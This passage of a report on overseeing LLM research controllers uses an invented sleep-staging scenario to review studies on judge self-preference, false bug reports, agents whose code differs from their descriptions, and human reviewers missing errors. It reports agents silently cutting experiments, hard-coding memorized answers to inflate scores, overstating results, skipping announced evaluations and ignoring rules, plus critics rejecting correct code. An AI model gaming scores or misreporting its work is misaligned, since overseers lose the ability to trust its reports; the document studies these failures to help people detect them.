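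*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that earlier measurements confused bias with quality, because a strong model may prefer its own answers when they are better. This objection is weaker here because Ansari and colleagues compared how different judges ranked the same answer. But their comparison can't show which judge was right, and the physicians' review isn't complete.

Choosing another model from the same developer may not help. Judges favoured answers from their own family by an average of 1.27 places, although that average includes each model's judgment of itself. Hiding the author's name doesn't help either, because the judges showed this bias with the names hidden. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found stronger self-preference where a judge recognized an output as its own, which suggests that judges can identify the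 author from the style.

### Critics that find real bugs and invent others

Code review provides the best evidence on separate critics, because tests can show whether the code was faulty. In Mahmud (2026), *RTLReviewBench*, 12 models reviewed 114 correct and 114 faulty pieces of hardware code. Eleven of them each missed at most 3.5% of the faulty pieces. But the 12 models also rejected 2% to 59% of the correct ones, depending on the model, sometimes for breaking requirements that weren't in the specification.

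A model can correctly reject a faulty piece for the wrong reason. Across all models, 94% of correct rejections named the real defect, but Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty pieces and correctly explained only 41% of them. In 15 cases a model gave its verdict and then argued for the opposite one. Gemma 4, for example, called a circuit correct and then explained why it was faulty. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points for three models that answer briefly. Asking them to trace the logic after the verdict didn't help.

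Current models invent fewer bugs than earlier ones. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), Jin and Chen reported that models often reject correct programs, and do so more often when they must also explain and fix the supposed problem. Farrag repeated the study with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026). With explanations and fixes required, the original models rejected an average of 60.7% of supposedly correct programs, compared with 20.3% for the newer models under the same scoring.

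Many of those programs turned out to be faulty. With corrected labels, the newer models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. They accepted about 1% of faulty programs either way. For the faulty programs that the models rejected, LLM judges found that 99.5% of the explanations located the planted defect. Of the fixes for those programs, 93.1% passed the tests. The fixes for correct programs were riskier. After Farrag excluded programs later shown to be defective, 35 of 121 of them failed the tests or didn't run.

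A critic's rejections are more reliable when faults are more common. If 10 of 100 programs are faulty, a critic with these error rates rejects about ten faulty programs and five correct ones, so a third of its rejections are wrong. If 50 are faulty, only about 6% of its rejections are wrong.

When most proposals fail, as they did for Safdar and Saadeldin's agent, a critic that writes "this may not improve the score" about every proposal will usually be right, but it won't help anyone choose among them.

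These code reviewers also had the advantage of a written requirement that they could check a short program against. A critic of the REM proposal could find a coding mistake in the amplitude features in the same way, but has no specification that would show whether those features will help to recognize REM sleep.

### Correct figures in defence of a wrong action

An LLM that has to explain a decision may defend it instead of assessing it. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) attached LLM explainers to a program that adjusts electricity generation to German demand. For each explainer, they selected 20 cases in which the program had moved generation in the wrong direction, meaning that demand next moved the other way and the program's own planner had rated an opposite action as better.

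GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 of 20 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. The explanations included the correct demand figures and forecast direction, but described the action as caution about costs, smoothing of demand or following the forecast. Similarly, a critic could cite the EMG model's F1 of zero correctly and use it to defend the wrong remedy.

The 80% to 95% rates are weaker evidence about LLMs in general than they appear. Raval and colleagues asked the explainers why the program had chosen its action and presented the choice as deliberate, so the task could reasonably be read as a request to justify it. They didn't test a neutral question, such as whether the action fitted the data. They also have no record of how they picked the cases, and at least two of the explainers were old models. They propose making the LLM compare the action with the next-best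 one, but they haven't tested that either. An easy precaution for an overseer is to ask whether the evidence supports the proposal, and what would support the main alternative, instead of asking for the reasons behind the proposal.

### Repair from error messages

An error message gives the critic information it couldn't have produced by rereading its own text. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that correction was more stable with outside sources than without them. In *SAGE-Loop*, Gu, Yu and Wen (2026) used an AutoML system to test how much an error message helps.

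Researchers collected 240 pieces of generated code that had failed on six public data sets and gave GPT-4o mini one attempt to recover from each failure. In three versions of the experiment, the LLM received the failed code with different amounts of feedback. In a fourth, it received only the original task and started again. The researchers counted how many of the new programs ran, and how many also came close to or beat a simple reference model on test data.

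| What the LLM received | Ran | Also good enough on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Failed code and a general notice of failure | 99 | 82 |
| Failed code and the type of error | 94 | 74 |
| Failed code and a specific diagnosis | 113 | 87 |
| Only the original task | 124 | 108 |

After the specific diagnosis, 14 more programs ran than after the general notice, a gain of 5.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.2). Counting only programs that were also good enough, the gain was 2.1 points, and the interval included zero. Starting again did better than either. Perhaps the failed code kept the LLM on a poor approach, which a repair could get to run but not make good. Of the 113 programs that ran after a specific diagnosis, 26 weren't good enough. A newer model might repair more, but an overseer still shouldn't take "error found and fixed" in a log as evidence of a good design.

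Outside evidence also has to address the point in doubt. Farrag gave the code reviewers the results of running the examples in each requirement. With corrected labels, this lowered false rejections by only 0.4 points, which could be chance. Many of the disputes concerned unusual inputs that the examples didn't cover. For the EMG model, there may be no error message at all, because code can run normally and still score zero.

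### When the critic agrees

Suppose half of a controller's diagnoses are wrong. A critic that approves 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones is useful, because its approval raises the probability that a diagnosis is right from 50% to 82%. If the critic shares the controller's mistakes and approves 80% of the wrong ones instead of 20%, its approval raises the probability only to 53%. The physician couldn't tell which critic wrote the approval, because the paragraph would read the same in both cases.

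Different LLMs make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 33% if they had guessed. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote reached only 84.3% accuracy, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

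Adding more critics therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) points to the same correction that statisticians use for multiple intervals from one patient. If the errors of *k* critics have a correlation of ρ, the critics are worth about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten critics with a ρ of 0.5 are therefore worth about 1.8. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. When Mahmud drew five reviews of each item from the same model, all five verdicts agreed on 93% to 94% of items, and majority voting didn't improve accuracy.

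*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports an extreme case from a search for security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Ten reviewing agents unanimously confirmed a flaw that would have helped attackers decrypt messages. Another session then compiled the software and ran three test cases, which showed that the flaw didn't exist. In another program, reviewers unanimously dismissed a flaw that later proved real.

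A critic from another developer can catch some of these shared errors. In one part of Agarwal's project, such a critic found mistakes in 3 of 19 fixes that reviewers from a single model family had approved. But different training doesn't help when the error is in the input. If the hospital's program computes the REM score incorrectly, every critic that reads the results file will start from the wrong number.

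### Two critiques of the REM proposal

A critique is informative if it brings new evidence, names a test that the proposal could fail, or makes a specific objection that the physician can judge. Here is an invented critique of the REM proposal that does none of these:

> The proposal targets a clear weakness and rests on well-established physiology. Amplitude features may be sensitive to noise and to differences between patients, so the results need careful validation. Overall, this is a well-motivated next step.

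Every sentence is reasonable. But an LLM could write this without opening the results file, and the warning about noise would fit almost any feature of any signal. The physician has nothing to look up and no reason to change the proposal. A more useful critique might look like this:

> The file lists one chin value per second, so the recorder has already computed the amplitude. Before training, average the stored values in each interval, divide by the median for that night, and report the AUC for REM against the other stages. If the AUC is below 0.6, drop the proposal. If it is near 0.8, report the current EMG model's AUC too. Similar values would mean the model needs a different cut-off, not new features.

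The first sentence could be false, but somebody can open the file and find out. The check takes minutes, and its possible results lead to different decisions. The critique also gives the thresholds before anyone knows the result, which makes a bad result harder to explain away. An engineer who disagrees with 0.6 has a specific number to dispute.

The physician can add facts about the hospital's patients that the critic cannot know. For example, people with REM sleep behaviour disorder keep their muscles active during REM sleep, so low muscle tone would be a poor sign of REM in a clinic that treats many of them. A physician at such a clinic can ask for the AUC separately for those patients. Somebody at the hospital has to run the check in any case, because neither the critic nor the controller has access to the recordings.

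## Checking the explanation of why a change worked

Suppose the hospital trains a new EMG model with amplitude features, its F1 for REM rises from zero to 0.50, and the controller adds this line to the manifest: "Amplitude features captured the loss of muscle tone in REM and raised F1 to 0.50." The physician can confirm the 0.50 in the results file. The rest of the line is a claim about cause, and the only evidence for it in that file is that the score rose after the change. A wrong claim can harm later cycles, because the controller rereads the manifest and may use those cycles to add amplitude features to other models.

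### When the code differs from the description

The score measures the program that ran, which may not be the one the controller proposed. In the sleep system, a smaller on-site LLM repairs simple bugs. Suppose the code for the amplitude features crashes because a list of numbers has the wrong length. The repair model could pad the list, shorten it, or drop the features and return to the old input. Each version would run and produce a score. Unless the results file describes the repair, the controller will attribute the score to amplitude features in all three cases.

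Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, measured how often reports by automated research agents differ from the code behind them. They took 188 code repositories from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve published models, each meant to come with the agent's own report. They couldn't audit 92, mostly because data or trained models were unavailable. They checked the other 96 by hand and found at least one mismatch in 28. The most common kind, in ten repositories, was a method whose central steps differed substantially from the description. In seven, test data or correct answers had leaked into training or tuning. One report credited a fall in error from 0.1829 to 0.1539 to a particular technique, but the code used a different one instead and ran without trouble.

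Running such code again doesn't expose the problem. Of the 33 repositories that reproduced their reported numbers, eight had a mismatch between code and description. Shen and colleagues built an automated auditor to detect these mismatches. It found 23 of the 28 faulty repositories but also flagged 16 of the 68 sound ones (both counts follow from its published accuracy and recall). A flag from such a tool is a good reason to inspect the code, but it doesn't prove that the code and description differ.

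Agents also cut corners when an experiment is hard to run. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, examined 30 runs in which agents tried to reproduce published machine-learning experiments, and found departures from the original in 17. Some runs departed in several ways: sixteen stopped before completing the experiment, six silently reduced settings such as the number of training rounds, and five replaced the core method with something trivial. In one run, the agent couldn't get a text generator to work and replaced it with a lookup of exact matches, which produced similar scores without any training. In four runs, the reduced scale reversed the conclusion. For example, with little data and training, a simple network beat the more elaborate one that had performed better in the original paper. An agent that explains such a result will be explaining a finding that doesn't hold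 at full scale.

Explanations of failure need the same check. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti et al., 2026) describes an agent that ran out of memory and concluded that its method "doesn't scale". The real cause was one large table of numbers that the program didn't need to store. After the agent replaced it, the method clearly beat the baseline. Another agent changed the number of evaluation samples to save time, which happened to improve its score and gave it an unfair advantage over competing methods.

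An engineer can check for all of this with a diff, a list of every line that differs between the old program and the one that ran. The diff has to cover the evaluation code too. Zimmer and colleagues require their agents to list, in every experiment report, the files and lines they changed. A physician can't read the diff, but can ask the engineer to describe each change in a plain sentence, then compare these sentences with the controller's description and look for anything that appears in only one of them. The description has to date from before the run, because the controller could later reword it to fit whatever ran. Yu and colleagues could compare code with published papers, but a controller's new idea is described only in the controller's own words.

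### The best of many attempts

Even if the right code ran, the score may have risen by luck. Training starts from random numbers set by a value called the seed, and the same design gets slightly different scores with different seeds. A search that keeps the highest-scoring design will therefore tend to favour designs that had a lucky seed, as well as designs that happen to suit the validation set.

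Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, give the standard formula for the size of this effect. If *J* equally good candidates have a true score of μ, and luck shifts each measured score independently with a standard deviation of *s*, the best measured score will on average be

μ + *s* × *c*(*J*)

Here *c*(*J*) is the average maximum of *J* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.04 for thirty. If thirty designs are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of one point, the winner will look about two points better than it is. The controller will then attribute those two points to whatever was special about the winning design. Because it proposed every design for a reason, it has an explanation for any winner.

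The sleep search is less exposed to this inflation because it made only about two attempts per model. Choosing the best of an original and two attempts inflates the score by about 0.85 standard deviations. This affects the validation scores in the manifest, which the controller explains, but not the 87.9% that Hardarson and colleagues report, as long as the test data played no part in the search.

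To find out how much of a gain was luck, an engineer can retrain the old and new designs with new seeds. The average must exclude the run that won the search, since the search chose it for its high score. The old design needs new runs too, because its original score may also have been lucky, in which case the search has been rejecting good changes that didn't beat an inflated score. With *K* new runs of each design, the standard error of the difference is *s*√(2/*K*). If *s* is one point, five runs of each give a 95% margin of about 1.2 points, enough to confirm a real gain of two points. Confirming a gain of half a point takes about 31 runs of each.

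People who compare small gains use far more runs. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post about LLMs competing to train an image classifier as fast as possible, scores every solution over 200 runs. With a standard deviation of one point, 200 runs would reduce the margin to 0.2 points.

Retraining with new seeds only rules out luck in training. If a design scored higher because it suits the particular patients in the validation set, it will keep scoring higher with every seed, and detecting this requires testing it on other patients.

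### One program or the idea behind it

The instruction "use amplitude features" can be implemented in several ways. One programmer might average the stored chin values over 30 seconds, another might divide them by the night's median, and a third might count how often they fall below a threshold. If one of these programs does well, the controller will probably attribute the gain to amplitude features in general, though the gain may depend on details missing from the controller's description.

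Ning and colleagues tested how far a good program overstates the idea behind it. They wrote down four ideas for improving a classifier, such as removing uninformative features or stopping training early, and had LLMs turn each description into code many times, each time in a fresh session. In the main comparison, on 18 data sets, they wrote five programs for each idea, chose the idea with the best average and kept its best program. Then they scored that program on new data, next to twelve fresh programs for the same idea. They did this once with an LLM that had only four calls to write and repair the code, and once with an agent that could read and edit files more freely. The gains over the unmodified classifier, in points of accuracy, were:

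| | Four calls | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen program, on the data used to choose it | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| The same program, on new data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Fresh programs for the same idea, on the same new data | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The first drop comes partly from selection noise, though the amount of training data also changed slightly between the two scores. The second drop, which they call the premium of the selected code, is 0.38 points with four calls (95% interval 0.08 to 0.82) and 0.45 points with the agent (0.05 to 1.12). Someone who read that an idea gains 1.5 points and had it implemented again would have got about a quarter of that gain.

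The premium varied widely across data sets, which the averages don't show. On the median data set, it was 0.03 points with four calls and 0.02 with the agent. When Ning and colleagues counted only programs that an LLM judged faithful to the description, the agent's average premium was 0.33 points, but leaving out one data set reduced it to 0.01. So the premium is usually negligible but occasionally large, and a hospital can't tell in advance which it will be.

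Repeating runs with new seeds wouldn't have revealed it. Between 69% and 83% of the programs scored exactly the same with all three seeds, while the scores of different programs for the same idea had a standard deviation of about one point. Neural networks are usually more sensitive to the seed than the classifier in this study, so seeds may account for more of the variation in sleep staging. But an engineer who gets the same score with five seeds has only shown that this particular program is stable.

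The remedy is to reimplement the idea several times from the written description alone. Whether that is worth the effort depends on what the hospital wants to do next. If it only wants to use its existing EMG model, it doesn't lose the part of the gain that came from that particular program, because it keeps the program. If the controller is going to apply the same idea to the eye sensor, someone will have to write a new program, and the average result of the reimplementations is a better forecast of how well that program will work. However, Ning and colleagues report that judging ideas by the average of five programs instead of one didn't clearly lead to better choices between them.

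### Changes that only work together

A new program often differs from the old one in more than one way, and the controller may credit the wrong difference. Suppose the diff for the EMG model shows two changes. The program now computes amplitude features, and it no longer includes the rescaling that erases differences in muscle tone. An ablation trains the missing combinations as well. The F1 scores for REM might be as follows (again invented):

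| | Rescaling kept | Rescaling removed |
|---|---|---|
| Old network | 0 | 0.46 |
| Network with amplitude features | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The features add at most 0.04, and nearly all of the gain comes from removing the rescaling. In the manifest, the controller credited the features with the full 0.50. Without the table, the physician would have had no reason to doubt that claim, because low muscle tone in REM is textbook knowledge and the score did rise.

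Zimmer and colleagues found that their agents tended to combine a successful change with a new idea, so they required them to change one thing at a time. In one project, an agent found two ways to improve the training of a language model. A normalization step lowered the model's error measure by about 3%, and weight decay, a standard technique, lowered it by about 2%. A test of all four combinations confirmed that the two together lowered it by about 5%. If the agent had introduced both at once, the normalization step, which looked new, would probably have been credited with the gain from weight decay too. Ordinary tuning can also account for most of a gain. In the image-classifier contest, according to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9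 and 9.75.

In that language-model project the two gains simply added up. Often they don't. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WhatWorkedBench*, ran every combination of four or six on-off options in programs for tasks such as classification, forecasting and image restoration. On 20 of 30 data sources, at least one option clearly helped with some settings of the others and clearly hurt with others, by more than 5% of the range of scores each way. In a program that finds heartbeats in an electrocardiogram, squaring one of the intermediate signals raised the score by 0.61 in one configuration and lowered it by 0.38 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. A statement such as "squaring helps" is neither true nor false until someone says what the other settings were. (Safdar and Saadeldin's agent met the same problem when three training choices reversed their effect on a new data set.)

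A controller that has found a good design may still be wrong about why it is good, because finding the best configuration doesn't require knowing what each part contributes. On 22 sources with 16 combinations of options each, a simple statistical method that measured ten combinations per source picked the best one on 15 sources. On 13 of those 15, it got the effect of at least one option wrong by more than 10% of the range of scores. An LLM agent with the same number of measurements picked the best combination in seven of 18 attempts and got all the effects right, within that tolerance, in one. The same model did better when it had to predict the score of every combination itself, beating a standard statistical model with the same measurements on 11 of 12 sources.

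This limits what an ablation can establish. The table for the EMG model holds for this network, this sensor and these recordings. If the controller later changes how the network pools information over time, the 0.04 for amplitude features could grow, vanish or turn negative.

### Agents that repair what they can't explain

An ablation is a controlled experiment, in which one thing changes and everything else stays fixed. Agents don't reliably run such experiments without being asked. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could find which variables directly affect an outcome in a simulated system. The variables had meaningless names, and the agents had a budget for observations and experiments. On one set of 15 tasks, two of six models ran about ten controlled experiments per task, and the other four ran at most one.

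The models were better at interpreting evidence than at gathering it. When Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the results of controlled experiments, it found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 tasks. With results from experiments that did not control the other variables, it did so in 9 of 15. When agents had to gather the evidence themselves, most of the errors that Liu and colleagues could trace came from the design of the experiments (94% in the simpler tasks and 85% in the harder ones). In the simpler tasks, a budget 125 times larger raised the share of correct answers from 17% to 78%, but even then the agent ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of tasks.

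Three models that had run no controlled experiments ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per task when given a written five-step procedure. They then found the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which ran such experiments without instructions, found them in every task. A hospital can therefore benefit somewhat from adding the procedure to the controller's instructions. It will probably benefit more if the engineer runs the ablation first, then gives the controller the table of results and asks for its explanation.

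*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation closer to medicine, in which agents investigated artificial organisms with 20 genes and one hidden fault. The agent could raise, lower or block each gene and observe the effects. It then had to name the fault before finding an intervention that restored the organism to health. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus named the right fault in only 55% of them and Sonnet in 35%. Changing a gene downstream of the fault can restore the organism by compensating for the fault without correcting it.

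The same thing could happen with the chin signal. If the new program takes its amplitude features from the signal before the rescaling step, they bypass the fault and the score for REM rises. The controller's explanation would be believable, but the rescaling step would still erase muscle tone for the other four EMG models.

In 91% of the sessions where experiments could distinguish the true fault from its rivals, the agent ran at least one such experiment, but it named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. Gogleva and colleagues then gave seven models complete records of such investigations. When the record included what each of two candidate faults predicted for every experiment, the models chose correctly in 88% to 100% of cases. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, they did so in only 51% to 74%. The models also tended to choose a candidate when a result couldn't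 separate the two, and recognized such results as uninformative only 30% to 53% of the time.

It therefore makes sense to write down the predictions before the ablation. If the EMG model failed because it lacked amplitude features, the old network's score should stay near zero when the engineer removes the rescaling. If the rescaling caused the failure, the old network should recover without any new features. The experiment is worth running only because the two explanations predict different scores. Writing the predictions down takes a minute, and a physician can then see from the table which one was right.

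Gogleva and colleagues also found that agents that had pushed the true cause both up and down named it correctly in 71% of sessions, compared with 4% for those that had pushed it in only one direction. Agents that already suspect the right gene may test it more thoroughly, so this doesn't prove that testing in both directions helps them identify it. The habit is still easy to copy. If removing the rescaling raised the score, putting it back into the new program should lower the score again.

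### Scores that come from memorized answers

A score can also rise because the program contains some of the answers. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on writing software that recognizes which verses of the Quran someone has recited from an error-filled transcript. Each agent worked alone in three runs of up to an hour and kept every change that improved the score. Codex's error score averaged 0.007 and Claude's 0.078, so Codex seemed to have done about ten times better.

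Much of that lead came from memorization. Codex's final programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers. One program had an entry that matched a single garbled transcript and returned its correct verse. Claude's programs contained none. The set-up made memorization easy because the agents were scored on the same recordings they were working on, and the error report printed the correct answer for every miss. The instructions did not forbid using those answers.

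In a second experiment, Askarbekuly and colleagues held back some recordings, told both agents they had done so, removed the correct answers from the error report, and isolated the runs from each other. The memorized verse numbers disappeared, and so did Codex's tenfold lead. On the main part of the task, Codex still did slightly better on the new recordings, with an error of 0.085 against Claude's 0.121, so its program was good, but the first score had exaggerated how good. Because four things changed at once, the experiment can't show which of them stopped the memorization.

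Askarbekuly and colleagues don't report whether Codex's notes mentioned the memorized verses, so their study leaves open whether someone who read Codex's explanation would have noticed the problem. It didn't show in the score, and they found it by counting six-digit numbers in the final code. The log they required for each experiment recorded the time, the version of the code, the parts of the score and whether the agent kept the change, but not a reason for it.

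The controller in the sleep system can't memorize patients this way because it never receives individual examples. It can still adapt to those patients cycle by cycle through the validation scores, which is slower but has a similar effect.

Agents also exaggerate their results when the code contains no trick. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which recent models tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents' write-ups overstated what they had achieved.

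Epoch could recognize the exaggeration because it had the human result to compare with. A hospital can make a rough version of this comparison by estimating how large the gain could have been. Zimmer and colleagues require their agents to work out the best possible case before trying an idea, because the agents tended to report any small improvement as a success. On the published results for *DualStabSleepNet*, even perfect recognition of REM would add only 0.022 to macro-F1. If a controller reports a "substantial improvement" of 0.002 for a model at that level, it has achieved about a tenth of the possible gain, and some of that may be due to chance.

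### Five checks in order

An engineer should start with the check that takes the least work and save unused data for the last one. A physician can demand all of these checks without being able to run them.

| Check | What the engineer does | What the physician can ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the code with the description | Lists every changed line, including the repair model's changes | Each change in a plain sentence, next to the controller's original description |
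| Repeat with new seeds | Trains the old and new designs five more times each | All ten scores, without the run that won the search |
| Ablate | Trains the combinations that are missing | The table of scores, with predictions written beforehand |
| Reimplement | Has at least three new programs written from the description alone | The score of every program, including the failures |
| Score once on untouched data | Runs the old and new designs on patients that played no part in the search | Both scores with their margins, and a record of every earlier use of these patients |

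Comparing the code comes first because, if there is a mismatch, the other checks will test a different change from the one described. For example, if the repair model had dropped the amplitude features, repeating the run would only measure the effect of the change without them. The engineer can stop if the gain disappears with new seeds. If it holds, the ablation shows which change produced it. Only a hospital that wants to reuse the idea elsewhere needs the reimplementation. The binary models are small and train separately, so ten or twenty extra training runs should be practical for a change that matters, though not for every cycle.

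The last score counts as independent evidence only once. If the engineer adjusts the model after a disappointing result and tests it on the same patients again, those patients have become part of the search, like the validation set. The engineer should therefore settle the design, the measure and the cut-off before opening the data. A good score on new patients shows that the model works on them. The engineer still needs the ablation to check the controller's explanation, because a model with the rescaling bug and a workaround could also score well.

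The physician should ask for files rather than assurances. The agents in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how often to have their work reviewed. Zimmer and colleagues' early agents announced full evaluations and then skipped steps. An instruction to repeat every result five times is useful, but ten scores in a results file are better evidence that the repeats were run.

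The physician can do some of this work. Before the first run, they can decide how large a gain would matter to patients, so that a gain of 0.002 isn't called a success afterwards. They can also choose the untouched patients, for example by including people with REM sleep behaviour disorder if the clinic treats them. Finally, they can check that nobody appears on both sides of the split, which requires only the list of patient numbers on each side. Most people in the home recordings of Sleep-EDF slept for two nights, so a program that divides the data by night will test the model on people it was trained on.

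## Whether explanations help people catch errors

A physician will ask for these checks only if something makes them suspicious. The hope is that reading a plain-language rationale will be enough to do that. To test this, researchers would have to give domain experts some proposals with known errors and some without, show the rationales to only half of the experts, and count the errors each half catches. They would also have to count the sound proposals each half rejects, because an expert who rejected every proposal would catch every error.

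Nobody appears to have tested whether explanations help domain experts who oversee an LLM controller catch its errors. Research on oversight contains few such measurements of any kind. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the field as mostly conceptual argument or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. A survey of AI in online investigations, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible practice. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) reports that most work on autonomous research agents tries to improve the agents, not to help scientists inspect their output. The evidence therefore comes from people in similar situations, some much closer to the physician's than others.

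### People who use automated machine learning

In at least one study, experts corrected an LLM's claims before an automated search. *What Should an LLM Know?* (2026) deals with software configuration, the choice of good settings for a program. An LLM wrote domain rules to give the search a better start, and human experts reviewed them. On one data set, two experts reviewed the same rules. Each approved six, but one modified two and the other marked two as uncertain. Both searches ended with a median score of 0.124, where lower is better, compared with 0.155 and 0.165 for two automated methods. Since the two reviews led to the same score, the disputed rules may not have mattered much, and we can't tell from the scores whether the experts identified the rules that were wrong.

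*XAutoML* (2022) studied domain experts directly, though with AutoML systems that had no LLM. Its 36 participants first saw the usual output: a text description of the best model, its test error and a plot of the training error. They then used a visual tool that showed more detail. Participants with domain expertise worked on data from their own field. Those in healthcare, for example, had a model that predicted stroke risk.

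After seeing the usual output, people who knew less about machine learning were more likely to say they understood what the model did (correlation −0.33). When the interviewer asked what it did, they repeated the purpose of the exercise, and they stayed convinced even when challenged. A sleep physician could make the same mistake, because knowing what a model of REM sleep is for feels a lot like knowing how it works.

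The visual tool seems to have helped. It showed precision and recall for each class, along with a small decision tree that imitated the model, so people could see roughly which rules the model followed. Most domain experts used these to discard the model the AutoML system first suggested. This is the most encouraging result for the physician, but everyone used the tool second, there was no control group, and the finding is an observation from the interviews rather than a count of good and bad models that people judged correctly.

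The domain experts also learned much more about the model than about the search, which is what a controller's rationale mostly describes. Their agreement that they had enough information to decide whether to use the model rose from 2.37 to 4.21 on a five-point scale. Their agreement that they had an idea of what had happened during the search rose only from 2.84 to 3.37, while data scientists' agreement rose from 2.88 to 4.19.

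Other AutoML studies measured trust without checking whether it was warranted. In *Trust in AutoML*, Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) showed 20 students with machine-learning experience screenshots of four models for approving loans. Three students would have deployed one of the models based on the basic screenshots, which included accuracy figures. Sixteen would have done so when screenshots of the same models also included a chart of the input data or a diagram of how the software had built new features.

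The students also sorted 27 kinds of information by how much each mattered for trust, and how the software engineered its features came 25th. Yet nine of the ten who saw a diagram of the feature engineering were willing to deploy a model. Drozdal and colleagues didn't test whether the models were fit for use, so the 13 extra people could have been better informed or just easier to persuade.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted problems in their study, *Interpreting Interpretability*, which makes it more informative. They gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 and a tool that charts how much each feature contributes to a prediction. They had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners in the data with 38, the average age, as careless handling of missing values might do. The chart therefore had a spike at 38. Four of the 11 noticed something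 wrong. One of the others said that the reason for the spike was unclear but that the explanation clearly showed the spike, and concluded that it made sense.

On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of six such issues and rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. They all used a tool, so the study can't show whether the charts helped a little or made the issues harder to find.

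In a follow-up survey of 197 people, Kaur and colleagues gave about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly more likely to voice a suspicion, and they rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did.

It isn't clear whether novices trust explanations more than experienced users do. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on a no-code platform. Ten novices rated them somewhat more favourably than ten machine-learning experts did, though the difference could be due to chance. Thys, Vanacken and Rovelo Ruiz (2025) had 24 people build models with an AutoML tool for novices, and the experienced users reported more trust and understanding. Neither study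 measured how many errors participants caught.

Studies of AutoML with an LLM assistant provide even less evidence. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Automated Machine Learning* (2025), Miguel-Morante, Rivero and colleagues say that their assistant turns users from passive observers into active participants, but their evaluation had no users. One outside AI expert gave the system 8 out of 10 for interpretability but couldn't fully observe how it engineered features or validated models. Its models did worse than an experienced user's on all eight data sets. *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management* (2025) recruited 15 users, but it compared an LLM interface with ordinary programming, mainly on accessibility and effectiveness.

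### People who check an agent's work

Programmers who supervise coding agents have a task more like the physician's, because the agent does the work and they decide whether to accept it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six small programming tasks each. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned everyone in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

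Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it.

People with more skill in the subject fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A physician may therefore be good at catching errors that involve sleep recordings but poor at catching errors in code, having advanced skill in the first and less than a beginner's in the second.

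Participants were more alert after a visible failure, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. If this pattern holds more widely, a controller that is usually right will be hard to supervise, because most of its mistakes will follow a run of good proposals.

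The study doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, which participants could request from the agent at any time. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) looks more closely at how people use them. Twenty-two people who analyse data at a software company judged an AI assistant's analyses, most of which contained errors. They could read a prose explanation, the code, and tables showing the data at each step. They often focused on the procedure and used the data only as support.

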